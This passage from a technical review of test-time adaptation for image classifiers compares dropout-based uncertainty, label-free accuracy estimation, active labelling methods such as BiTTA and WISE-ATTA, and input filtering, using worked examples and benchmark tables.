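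Where dropout is placed in the network also matters. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested several placements on cropped traffic photographs in seven classes, under real bad weather and simulated rain and fog. Dropout in the layers that extract features worked best for rain, which mainly disturbs local features. Fog and unusual objects required dropout in the last layers. A camera system exposed to both rain and fog could use the best placement for each only if it first identified the weather. With well-chosen layers, dropout came close to an ensemble of separately trained networks with less computation. In one earlier benchmark that the paper reviews, ensembles handled shifted data better than dropout, and in another, no method became suitably less certain as the shift grew.

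### Estimating accuracy without labels

Dropout can also help judge the whole model instead of single inputs. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates an adapting model's error as the share of dropout predictions that differ from the prediction made without dropout, averaged over ten passes and all the inputs in a batch.

This works under two assumptions. The first is that the model is well calibrated. Suppose that, of all the networks dropout could produce, 70% call a certain kind of picture a geyser and 30% call it a bridge. If the model is well calibrated, 70% of such pictures are geysers and 30% are bridges. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and two randomly chosen networks agree with the same probability, so the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 0.42. The second assumption is that the ordinary network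 and its dropout versions behave like independent draws. That can hold only roughly, since they share all their weights.

Collapse breaks the calibration assumption, because the model becomes confident, consistent and wrong. AETTA corrects for this by multiplying the disagreement by

(entropy of the batch's average prediction / ln C)^(−3),

where C is the number of classes. If a batch's predictions cover all the classes evenly, the factor is 1. If the entropy is 60% of its maximum, the factor is 4.6, and a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 46%.

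The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each batch's estimated and true accuracy on streams of changing corruptions. Each figure is an average over six adaptation methods.

| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, with a temperature correction | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on held-out familiar data with labels | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
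| Agreement with the original model on adversarially altered inputs | 20.5 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

AETTA did best on average, and its advantage was largest on CIFAR-100-C, where Tent and EATA collapse and average confidence is misleading. But for SoTTA on ImageNet-C its gap was 19.2 points, worse than the 14.3 from held-out data, and for EATA on single CIFAR-100-C corruptions it was 20.2, against 8.2 for the adversarial comparison. With gaps this large, AETTA, like a small set of labelled pictures, can detect a collapse but cannot choose between two similar entropy cut-offs.

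The correction factor also assumes that each batch contains many classes. A camera over a motorway sees mostly cars and lorries, and AETTA would treat that as a collapse and overstate the error. It can also overstate the error on a balanced stream with many classes. If a batch has 64 fully certain predictions, each for a different class, the entropy of their average is only ln 64, or 4.16, against a maximum of 6.91 for 1,000 classes. The factor would be 4.6 even if every prediction were right.

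Lee and colleagues used the accuracy estimates to decide when to restore the original weights. They reset the model if the last five estimates were lower than the five before them, or if one fell below a floor such as 20%. This raised accuracy by 48.6 points for EATA and 36.8 for Tent, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA. The average gain over the six methods was 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 for resetting whenever the corruption changed, which requires information that is unavailable in deployment. SAR's own recovery step did not help EATA. Resets triggered by dropout therefore seem most useful for methods that are likely to collapse.

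### Consistency as the training objective

BiTTA and AETTA need several extra passes for every input. EATA-C, introduced by Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, needs only one, and only for inputs that pass EATA's two filters. The extra pass uses a smaller sub-network, made by skipping some blocks of layers at random. The networks were trained with the same kind of skipping, so these sub-networks are similar to those used in training.

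EATA-C replaces EATA's objective with two terms. The first moves the sub-network's prediction towards a blend of that prediction and the full network's. If both give "bridge" a probability of 0.6 and agree on the other classes, this term changes nothing, whereas entropy minimisation would push 0.6 towards 1. The second term lowers the sub-network's entropy when the two networks predict the same class and raises it when they predict different ones. For the foggy picture in the first example, with pass 2 as the sub-network, this second term would make the model less certain, whereas BiTTA would leave the picture out.

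Tan and colleagues say the first term reduces model uncertainty and the second reflects uncertainty in the data. These labels are loose, because both signals come from comparing two versions of one network, and the entropy split counts such disagreement as epistemic, or model, uncertainty. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch can also mean a picture is too complex for the model.

The table shows accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with no resets between corruptions.

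| | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, ECE (%) | ViT, accuracy (%) | ViT, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 33.7 | 2.7 | – | – |
| SAR | 44.0 | 10.3 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5 | 5.7 | 66.7 | 5.1 |

EATA-C cut the ECE by about 60% or more on both networks and raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the ResNet and 4.1 on the transformer. Tan and colleagues also tested the parts of the method on the transformer, with resets between corruptions. The consistency term alone reached 65.6% accuracy and the entropy term alone 53.4%. Without the filters, the full objective reached 66.4% with an ECE of 2.6%. Adding the filters, which choose the inputs to adapt on, lowered accuracy to 65.9% and raised the ECE to 3.3%, but saved about a third of the backward passes.

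In a separate timing test with a stricter entropy cut-off, EATA-C took 402 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 346 for EATA and 518 for Tent. On the transformer, EATA-C used a learning rate of 0.1 and EATA used 0.001, but their objectives produce gradients of different sizes, so the learning rates alone do not show which method made larger updates.

Tan and colleagues also ran tests on real road scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, which are closer to the camera's problem. The task was to label every pixel, and the score was mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap. Over ten rounds through the four conditions, the unadapted network averaged 56.7%, EATA 57.0%, CoTTA 58.4% and EATA-C 61.6%. In fog, EATA-C scored 71.0% in the first round and 72.0% in the tenth, compared with 69.1% without adaptation.

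### Agreement in medical images

In *TEGDA*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues use dropout agreement to judge predicted outlines of organs and tumours in medical scans. The standard measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the two regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so identical outlines score 1. TEGDA averages the Dice scores between the ordinary prediction and each of ten dropout predictions, made with a dropout rate of 0.5.

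This average is too optimistic, because the passes usually agree about the interior of an organ and differ only near its edge. TEGDA therefore multiplies it by 1 minus the ratio of the average pixel entropy to its maximum. If the agreement is 0.92 and the entropy is 15% of the maximum, the score is 0.92 × 0.85, or 0.78. On heart scans from one scanner manufacturer, these scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the true Dice scores, while entropy, variance and a dropout-based accuracy estimate had lower correlations.

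TEGDA keeps every scan and uses the score as a weight, so a scan with a low score contributes less to the pseudo-label loss. TEGDA also moves that scan's features towards those of earlier scans that scored in the top 10%, which gives the model a better pseudo-label to learn from.

| Average Dice score (%) | Heart, manufacturer B | Heart, manufacturer C | Heart, manufacturer D | Children's brain tumours |
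|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.1 | 69.2 | 79.9 | 53.2 |
| Tent | 80.7 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 56.3 |
| TEGDA | 83.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 58.3 |

The heart network was trained on scans from a fourth manufacturer's scanners, and the tumour network on scans of adult patients. Only part of TEGDA's gain comes from dropout. When Zhou and colleagues chose the stored scans by entropy instead of dropout agreement, and kept the other weights fixed, the average was 82.1% for manufacturer B and 56.2% for brain tumours. Choosing the scans by dropout agreement raised both averages by about one point, and using the agreement score to set the weights added another 0.7 to 1.0 points.

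## If a person can label a few inputs, which ones should be sent?

The same scores can be used to choose inputs for a person to label, but the uncertain inputs are then the ones to send. As explained in the first section, a label raises the logit of the true class by 1 minus that class's current probability, so it has the most effect when the model gives that class a low probability.

The true class is unknown until a person labels the input, but averaging this push over the model's probabilities gives an expected push of 1 − Σ p_k². For the three inputs in the earlier ranking example, the expected push is 0.52 for B, 0.48 for A and 0.17 for C, so B should go to the person first. This average can be misleading when the probabilities are wrong. If the model classifies a bridge as a geyser with 97% probability, the expected push is only about 0.06, far below the push that the correct label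 would produce.

### SimATTA: uncertain inputs, spread out

In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) introduced that term for updating a model during use with the help of a few labels. The method classifies each batch, selects a few inputs for labelling within a fixed budget, and updates the model on them. A label can therefore improve only later predictions.

SimATTA uses two entropy thresholds. Inputs with entropy below the lower threshold get pseudo-labels from a frozen copy of the original model. Inputs above the higher threshold are candidates for a person to label, and SimATTA leaves out everything in between.

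To choose among the candidates, SimATTA groups them with the already labelled inputs by their features. If a group contains a labelled input, SimATTA requests no new label, because it already has one for that kind of picture. Otherwise, it requests a label for the input closest to the group's centre. Suppose a batch has 12 uncertain foggy pictures, of which nine resemble a lorry that the operator labelled earlier and three show a type of bus the camera has not recorded before. The operator labels one bus and no lorries. SimATTA then trains on all the stored labels and pseudo-labels, usually weighting the two sets by their sizes.

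Gui and colleagues tested the idea behind the two thresholds on PACS by training one network on the 2,000 inputs with the lowest entropy and another on the 2,000 with the highest. On the new picture styles, the loss was 0.80 for the low-entropy network and 0.34 for the high-entropy one. On the original style, the losses were 0.56 and 2.51. Training on uncertain inputs therefore helped more on the new styles, while training on confident ones better preserved performance on the original style.

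Gui and colleagues also prove that labelled test inputs tighten an upper bound on the test error. If a share λ of the training set comes from the original data, and the loss weights the data in the same proportions, the bound on the excess error is

λA + B,

where A grows with the difference between the original and test data, and B shrinks as the training set grows. Without labelled test inputs, λ is 1. However, the bound doesn't help to choose inputs. It treats the labelled inputs as a random sample of the test data, whereas SimATTA picks them deliberately.

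In the main experiment, a network trained on photographs was given art paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn. With at most 300 labels, SimATTA classified 76.9%, 70.9% and 75.4% correctly, compared with 68.1%, 64.9% and 54.6% for batch statistics alone. Its accuracy on photographs afterwards was 98.8%, down from 99.7%.

The entropy threshold for candidates may matter less than the clustering. When Lee and colleagues tuned SimATTA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best threshold they found was 0.001. A prediction needs a confidence of about 99.99% to have an entropy that low, so nearly every input was a candidate and the clustering determined which ones were sent for labelling.

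### BiTTA: right or wrong?

Naming one class out of many is slow. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and were wrong 12.7% of the time. A yes/no judgement of whether two pictures belonged to the same category took 1.6 seconds and was wrong 0.8% of the time. Judging whether a predicted label is correct may take a little longer.

In each batch of 64, BiTTA selects the three inputs whose predicted class has the lowest average probability across the dropout passes, and a person marks each prediction right or wrong. BiTTA stores up to 64 right predictions and up to 64 wrong ones. Its updates raise the probability of the predicted class for the right ones and lower it for the wrong ones. It also self-trains on the other inputs in the batch that pass the agreement rule.

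A "no" is much weaker than a label. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1 on the logits for the foggy bridge from the first section, using a single pass instead of the dropout average.

| | Geyser | Bridge | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| After the answer "not a geyser" | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| After the label "bridge" | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |

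The "no" lowers the logit of "geyser" and raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. Most of the probability that "geyser" loses goes to "bridge", but "ship" also gains a little, although nobody suggested it.

With this loss, the gradient on the predicted class's logit has size 1 minus the class's probability, whether the person answers yes or no. BiTTA's rule therefore picks the inputs that cause the largest updates. But if the model predicts "geyser" at 97% and the person says no, the gradient lowers that logit with a size of only 0.03, so BiTTA could hardly correct a confident mistake even if it asked about one. The loss that Lee and colleagues gave the competing methods for wrong predictions has a gradient equal in size to the probability itself, here 0.97.

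Some large updates carry little information. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a yes/no answer about the predicted class carries the most information, one bit, when that class has a probability of 0.5. At 0.05 it carries only 0.29 bits, because the person will almost certainly say no, and at 0.97 it carries 0.19. A full label carries more information the more evenly the probabilities are spread across the classes. By this measure, the best inputs to send are borderline ones for yes/no questions and the most uncertain ones for full labels.

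### What the answers add

Lee and colleagues tested the two parts of BiTTA, feedback and self-training, separately on CIFAR-10-C with changing corruptions. Feedback alone reached 58.90% accuracy, self-training alone 82.64%, and the two together 87.20%. Adding feedback to self-training therefore raised accuracy by 4.6 points, using about 7,000 judgements across 150,000 pictures.

Training on feedback alone did nearly 20 points worse than re-estimating the batch statistics. BiTTA also re-estimates them, so the training on feedback alone must have damaged the network. The penalty for wrong predictions is a plausible cause, because it pushes harder as the probability of the rejected class falls and never indicates the right class. The self-training probably keeps the network stable while the feedback corrects it.

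The next table compares the full method with SimATTA and with SAR, the entropy filter with a sharpness-aware update. All the streams change without resets, and each method that asks a person gets at most three answers per batch.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | PACS, one style at a time | PACS, styles mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics, no answers | 78.42 | 53.66 | 36.30 | 61.81 | 57.82 |
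| SAR, no answers | 78.72 | 60.65 | 39.68 | 62.25 | 58.25 |
| SAR, yes/no on random inputs | 83.78 | 60.70 | 39.82 | 62.32 | 58.41 |
| SimATTA, yes/no | 81.09 | 43.69 | 26.06 | 62.63 | 69.21 |
| SimATTA, full labels | 83.13 | 55.86 | 33.31 | 75.80 | 77.47 |
| BiTTA, yes/no | 87.20 | 62.49 | 40.85 | 75.57 | 72.18 |

BiTTA did best on the three corruption benchmarks, but on CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C it beat SAR, which was run without any yes/no answers, by less than two points. Lee and colleagues' headline gain of 13.3 points is an average over competing methods, several of which collapsed. When they gave DeYO, the shuffling method, the same number of answers as BiTTA, it came within 0.2 points of BiTTA on Tiny-ImageNet-C and 1.2 on CIFAR-100-C.

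They also conclude that BiTTA consistently beats SimATTA with full labels. That was true on the corrupted images, but on PACS SimATTA was slightly ahead when the styles came one at a time and 5.3 points ahead when they were mixed. Full labels may help more when the style of the pictures changes, or SimATTA's clustering may suit the seven classes of PACS better. SimATTA took 45 seconds per batch on Tiny-ImageNet-C, about 11 times as long as BiTTA.

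The largest gain came on ColoredMNIST, where colour misleads the network. BiTTA reached 96.8% accuracy and SimATTA with yes/no answers reached 93.7%. The next best method, SoTTA with answers on random inputs, reached 59.5%. ColoredMNIST has only two classes, so a "no" to the predicted class identifies the right one, and each answer gives as much information as a label. The result suggests that a few answers can undo a misleading association that entropy filters make worse.

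### Five ways to choose the questions

Lee and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing the inputs for BiTTA's three questions on CIFAR-10-C: at random, by maximum entropy, by minimum confidence, by minimum energy and by dropout. Dropout worked best, and they suggest that this is because overconfidence during adaptation makes the other scores miss the most informative inputs.

Overconfidence is a reasonable explanation, but there are others. BiTTA trains on the average of the dropout passes, so the dropout rule picks the inputs that produce the largest updates under BiTTA's loss. A rule based on ordinary confidence matches that loss less closely. The possible sign error described earlier may also explain the weak result for energy.

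The advantage over plain confidence is probably small, since replacing dropout with it throughout BiTTA cost only 1.3 points.

The comparison ranks scores for choosing which inputs a person should label. The best score for self-training could be different, because in self-training the model trains on its own wrong predictions instead of having a person correct them.

Lee and colleagues randomly chose which inputs to label on three larger datasets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects) and VisDA-2021, a benchmark from a competition on shifted data. They judged a random choice sufficient because most predictions were already unconfident and wrong. BiTTA raised the unadapted network's accuracy from 14.4% to 36.6% on ImageNet-C, from 33.1% to 38.6% on ImageNet-R and from 27.4% to 29.3% on VisDA-2021, so about two thirds of predictions were still wrong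 after adaptation.

Another reason to avoid the most uncertain inputs on such data is that a yes/no answer about them carries little information. With 1,000 classes, the least certain prediction in a batch may have a probability of 0.02, and the model would learn almost nothing from a "no". A random choice includes more predictions near 0.5, where a yes/no answer is most informative.

### Wrong and late answers

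To simulate human mistakes, Lee and colleagues also flipped some of the answers on CIFAR-10-C. BiTTA stayed more accurate than SimATTA at every error rate they tried, which they attribute to its use of many confident unlabelled inputs. But a wrong answer stays in use for a long time. If half of the answers are "yes", each store of 64 predictions takes about 43 batches to replace, and BiTTA trains on its contents three times per batch.

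An AI model could label the inputs instead of a person. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supply full labels to SimATTA. About 40% of the labels were wrong, and SimATTA's accuracy dropped considerably. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they may struggle with the same fog and noise as the model they are correcting.

Answers can also arrive late. A late answer is still correct, but the conditions may have changed by then, for example because fog has lifted. BiTTA lost little accuracy when answers came several batches late or when the person skipped batches, while SimATTA lost a lot with skipped batches. However, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) report in *WISE-ATTA* that active methods deteriorate sharply with late labels. BiTTA may tolerate delay better because it reuses each answer for many batches and learns mostly from unlabelled inputs.

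### The most uncertain inputs, borderline ones or a varied set?

Later methods have moved away from sending the most uncertain inputs for labelling. EATTA, from *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), needs only one label per batch and chooses an input whose prediction is sensitive to small changes in its features. Such inputs tend to have low or moderate entropy. HILTTA, from *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), combines a few labels in each batch with the unlabelled inputs and also uses labels to choose between versions of the model.

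WISE-ATTA, Huzaifa and colleagues' method, requests labels for inputs whose predictions are still changing. It keeps a second copy of the model whose weights are a running average of past weights, and measures the Euclidean distance between the two copies' probabilities for each input. Suppose the current model gives a picture probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the averaged model gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the distance is 0.28. If it gives the same probabilities as the current model, the distance is 0 and the picture is a poor candidate for labelling, even if the prediction is uncertain.

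On ImageNet-R, Huzaifa and colleagues compared the inputs that each rule selected. Maximum entropy gave the weakest results. It chose highly ambiguous pictures whose predictions had barely changed, and they argue that one label on such a picture gives the model too little direction. WISE-ATTA did best, choosing moderately uncertain pictures whose predictions had changed a lot.

The next table shows average error on ImageNet-C with one or more labels per batch. "EATA's filters" means EATA without its penalty on changing the weights.

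| Method | Labels per batch of 64 | Error without resets (%) | Error with resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| EATA's filters | 0 | 56.9 | 52.0 |
| SimATTA | 3 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3 | 51.6 |

One well-chosen label did better than three chosen by SimATTA or HILTTA. When the experimenters reset the weights before each corruption, EATA's filters, which use no labels, beat every method with labels except WISE-ATTA, which was only 0.4 points better. Without resets, errors have more time to accumulate, and WISE-ATTA's advantage was 3.6 points. It was larger for a vision transformer on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-K (a set of sketches), where the average error was 56.6%, compared with 61.4% for EATA's filters.

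Huzaifa and colleagues also consider when to request a label. Their rule counts the low-entropy predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches. It relaxes this requirement if it has used too little of its label budget so far and tightens it if it has used labels too quickly. This differs from the usual advice to request labels when the model is unsure. They reason that a model doing reasonably well can make good use of one correction, whereas a badly confused one cannot.

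With one label for every two batches on ImageNet-C and no resets, this rule gave an error of 54.2%, compared with 54.9% when the same labels were spread evenly. With resets, it lowered the error from 53.8% to 52.3%, which was no better than EATA's filters without labels. Most of the benefit came from the first few labels. On ImageNet-K, labelling one batch in five reduced a transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%, and labelling three in five came close to labelling them all. The rule has a weakness, because a collapsing model also makes many low-entropy predictions, and a high count would then be a result of the collapse.

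ACTOR, from *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), needs fewer labels because it reuses them. It works on models like CLIP that match pictures to text. It first requests labels for uncertain inputs until it has enough, then compares each new uncertain input with the labelled ones. If the closest labelled inputs agree on a class and their features are near enough, ACTOR applies that class. Otherwise it requests a label, as long as the budget lasts. Like SimATTA, it requests labels for uncertain inputs that are unlike those already labelled.

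For the roadside camera, it seems sensible for an operator to answer yes/no questions about pictures whose predicted label has a probability near one half, and to fully label a few uncertain pictures that resemble nothing labelled so far. Neither rule would select the picture of a bridge that the model labels a geyser with 97% confidence, so the operator should also check an occasional picture chosen at random.

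## Does it matter which inputs are chosen?

Confidence and entropy filters assume that a model learns best from inputs it has probably classified correctly. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing those inputs, and Tent's accuracy fell surprisingly little.

### Learning without the right answers

The researchers divided the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at level 3 into an adaptation set and a held-out set. For values of k from 1 to 50, they made copies of the adaptation set without the images whose true class was among the model's top k guesses before adaptation. At k = 1, this left only images the model initially misclassified. They ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the held-out images every ten steps.

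| Images removed from the adaptation set | Gain in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| All that the model first classified correctly | 10.50 |
| All whose true class was in the top ten | 7.88 |

Tent kept 85% of its gain without the images that were classified correctly at the start, and 64% when the near misses were removed too. The initially correct images made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. The remaining images must therefore have averaged about 3.65, far above EATA's cut-off of 2.76, so EATA would have rejected many of them. An unadapted ResNet-50 classifies only 27.6% of images with this noise correctly, so the 45% was probably measured with batch statistics recomputed on the test images. The gains in the table would then be in addition to the gain from recomputing those statistics.

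In an appendix, Press and colleagues removed images by entropy instead of correctness. The result was similar, and Tent gained nearly as much accuracy without many of its lowest-entropy images.

The entropy gradient may explain part of this. At an entropy of 3.65, a step raises the logit of every class with a probability above 2.6% (e^(−3.65)). The update favours a small group of plausible classes over hundreds of implausible ones, and the true class is often in that group even when it is not the top prediction. Also, the starting model misclassified these images, but as it improved it probably began to classify some of them correctly. Later steps would then have learned from correct predictions.

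### Clusters that tighten, then drift

Press and colleagues explain the result by how the features, which they call embeddings, change during adaptation. Entropy minimisation pulls the features of similar images into tighter groups. At first, the groups stay close to the features of training images from the same classes, and accuracy rises. After many steps, they move away from the training data, and accuracy falls. On this account, an image with a wrong label can still be useful if it helps tighten the right group.

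To test this, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted ImageNet pictures, looking only at images from 16 broad classes, and tracked the silhouette score and the shift distance. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each image, it is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the image's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If b is 5, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as a shrinks from 2 to 1. The shift distance is the average distance between the centres of these clusters and the training classes matched to them. They used clean validation images to locate the training classes.

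The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and while it was declining. During the improvement, the rise in the score had a correlation of 0.70 with the gain in accuracy. The shift distance hardly changed during the improvement but grew during the decline, when its growth had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

These are correlations across datasets, and Press and colleagues did not test whether preventing the drift would preserve accuracy. They also defined the two phases by whether accuracy rose or fell, so the phases are not independent evidence. Still, the account fits the collapses described earlier, in which a model produces tidy clusters that no longer match the right classes. It also implies that the number of steps matters at least as much as the choice of inputs.

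### Why EATA's experiment pointed the other way

Niu and colleagues had used the same corruption at the same level to justify EATA's filter. They sorted the images by entropy, ran Tent on a chosen share of the highest- or lowest-entropy ones, and measured the adapted model's accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy images helped more than high-entropy ones, and adding images with very high entropy lowered accuracy.

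The two findings are compatible because the experiments removed images from opposite ends of the entropy ranking. Press and colleagues removed the images that a filter would keep and showed that the model still learns from the rest. They did not remove the most uncertain images, so they did not measure what a filter gains. Niu and colleagues compared the two ends and found that the certain images work better. An uncertain image can be useful on average and still be less useful than a certain one, and adapting on the images with the highest entropy can be worse than not adapting at all.

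The choice of images used for scoring may explain some of the difference. Niu and colleagues tested on images that included those used for adaptation. An adaptation step on one image strengthens the answer the model already gives for it, so wrong answers on uncertain images become harder to correct. This would make adapting on high-entropy images look worse in their test, but not in a test on held-out images. The effect is probably small, since Tent changes few parameters and uses the same ones for thousands of images.

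The amount of training also differs. Press and colleagues trained on every reduced set for the same 1,000 steps. If they used batches of 64 images, as in their other runs, the model processed 64,000 images, more than the 50,000 in the corruption, so it must have seen some of them more than once. One pass through all 50,000 takes about 780 steps, and a pass through a smaller share takes fewer. If Niu and colleagues made a single pass, their comparison varied both the choice of images and the length of training.

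The learning rate is less likely to explain the disagreement. Niu and colleagues used 0.00025 on ImageNet, and Press and colleagues report the same value for their later runs with a related method.

### Does filtering mainly buy stability?

The removal test ran for 1,000 steps on a single corruption of medium severity, where Tent works even without selection. Selection seems to matter more in harder conditions. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, EATA's two filters lowered Tent's error by 0.4 points at severity level 1 and by 5.5 points at level 5.

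As another check, Niu and colleagues tested whether Tent could match EATA, which takes larger steps, by using a higher learning rate.

| Error on Gaussian noise (%) | EATA, 0.00025 | Tent, 0.00025 | Tent, 0.001 | Tent, 0.002 | Tent, 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Level 5 | 65.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 |

At level 3, quadrupling Tent's learning rate recovered about half of EATA's advantage. At level 5, every increase made Tent worse, and at a learning rate of 0.0025 it did worse than batch statistics alone (84.5%). So larger steps explain a good part of EATA's advantage on medium noise but none of it on severe noise, where the filter may make large steps safe.

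Longer streams also widened the gap. On level 5 noise, EATA beat Tent by 1.1 points with 256 images, by 3.5 with 2,048 and by 6.7 with 10,000. Part of this growth is expected, because four steps on 256 images cannot separate two methods by much. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions at level 3, Tent improved on the unadapted network by 1.7 points and EATA by 12.8, though EATA's penalty on weight changes may account for some of the difference.

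Filtering inputs can also lower the error when adaptation is stable. On ImageNet-R, where only the style changes, Tent did not collapse and lowered the error from 63.8% to 57.7%. The filters lowered it further, to 54.5%.

### When too few inputs pass

A strict filter can also stop a model from learning. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared batch statistics, Tent and their own version of EATA on CIFAR-10-C. They tested all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, starting each test from a fresh copy of the same network.

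| Accuracy (%) | Severity 1, average | Severity 5, average | Impulse noise, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.90 | 56.49 | 27.08 |
| Batch statistics only | 90.37 | 79.56 | 63.73 |
| Tent | 90.87 | 81.42 | 66.96 |
| EATA | 90.41 | 79.69 | 63.96 |

EATA performed almost the same as batch statistics. Across the 75 conditions, its accuracy differed from that of batch statistics by 0.09 points on average, and from Tent's by 1.08 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that EATA's reliability filter restricted learning. They did not report how many inputs passed the filter, but the number can be estimated from their settings.

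The likely cause is the other filter, which rejects predictions too similar to the running average. Guha Majumdar and Saha set its cut-off to the ImageNet value of 0.05 instead of the 0.4 that Niu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. When the running average gives all C classes equal probability, even a fully certain prediction has a cosine similarity of 1/√C to it, and a less certain one has more. That minimum is 0.03 for 1,000 classes, 0.10 for 100 and 0.32 for ten, so a cut-off of 0.05 rejects every input unless there are more than 400 classes. On balanced CIFAR-10-C batches, almost nothing could pass after the first batch, which has no running average to compare with.

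The penalty on weight changes was also stronger, with a multiplier of 2,000 instead of the 1 used in the original CIFAR-10 experiments. Either this penalty or the cut-off could have kept the weights close to their starting values. With their own settings, Niu and colleagues found that an average of 8,153 of 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images were used for updates, and that EATA's error was 19.7%, against 20.2% for Tent and 28.4% without adaptation. The 2026 result therefore shows the effect of reusing a cut-off on a dataset with fewer classes, and does not show that EATA is generally inactive on CIFAR-10-C.

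Severe corruption can also leave an entropy filter with too few inputs to adapt on, because fewer predictions are certain. The roadside camera could log the share of inputs that pass each filter, which needs no labels. A share close to zero would mean that the camera is doing little more than batch-statistics adaptation, but with more computation.

In some conditions it was better not to adapt at all, whichever inputs were chosen. Tent did worse than the unadapted network in six of the 75 conditions, and batch statistics and EATA did worse in seven. These were mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast and focus, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. At the lowest level of brightness change, batch statistics lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, EATA by 0.89 and Tent by 1.14. Most of the harm came from replacing good training statistics with noisier ones from a batch,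 and filtering the inputs used for the update can't prevent that.

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran 256 batches from six corruptions without resetting the weights, and no method collapsed. On Gaussian noise, Tent improved from 74.37% on the first encounter to 76.37% on the second, while EATA and batch statistics both scored 72.46% each time. These results are weak evidence about other data. Press and colleagues call CIFAR-10 an outlier because earlier work found that Tent did not degrade there even after 100 million images, whereas it eventually does on ImageNet-scale data.

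### The same filter with different outcomes

Comparisons between filters are based on the assumption that the filter largely determines how well a method does. In the five DeYO runs by Shamsi and colleagues described earlier, changing only the random seed moved accuracy by 12 points. The runs ended almost equally far from the original parameters, at distances of 0.88 to 0.95, but about 0.5 apart from one another, so they had moved in different directions. A gap of two or three points between two filters, measured with one seed in such unstable conditions, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

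Their multi-copy method also filters inputs before each update. The next table shows what it adds on a stream that mixes all 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| SAR | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| DeYO | 31.4 | 57.1 |
| Three copies, averaged | 33.1 | 60.6 |
| Three copies with a diversity penalty | 34.4 | 61.4 |

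On the transformer, DeYO's filter and weights gained nearly 25 points over Tent, and averaging three copies added 3.5 more. Choosing inputs therefore accounted for most of the gain on this stream, as expected if filters mainly prevent collapse. Shamsi and colleagues measure their gains, 3 points on the ResNet and 4.3 on the transformer, against DeYO, though they describe them as improvements over the best baseline. SAR was a stronger baseline than DeYO on both networks and beat all the multi-copy versions on the ResNet.

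They also added the diversity penalty to unfiltered Tent. With single-image batches and a transformer, this averaged 53.6% on seven noise and blur corruptions, against 52.9% for DeYO and 51.5% for plain Tent. DeYO was ahead on six of the seven, but its average was lower because it got 38.4% on zoom blur, where unfiltered Tent with the penalty got 52.5%. The filter gave better results when the run went well but did not prevent a bad run. Keeping three copies roughly triples the computation for each prediction, which could be too much for a camera.

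### Resetting instead of selecting

If adaptation helps for a limited number of steps and then does harm, a simple remedy is to stop before the harm starts. RDumb, a method from 2023, restores the model's original weights every 1,000 steps. With batches of 64, that is every 64,000 images, or about 18 hours for a camera that classifies one picture a second. The reset needs no labels and no estimate of whether adaptation has gone wrong.

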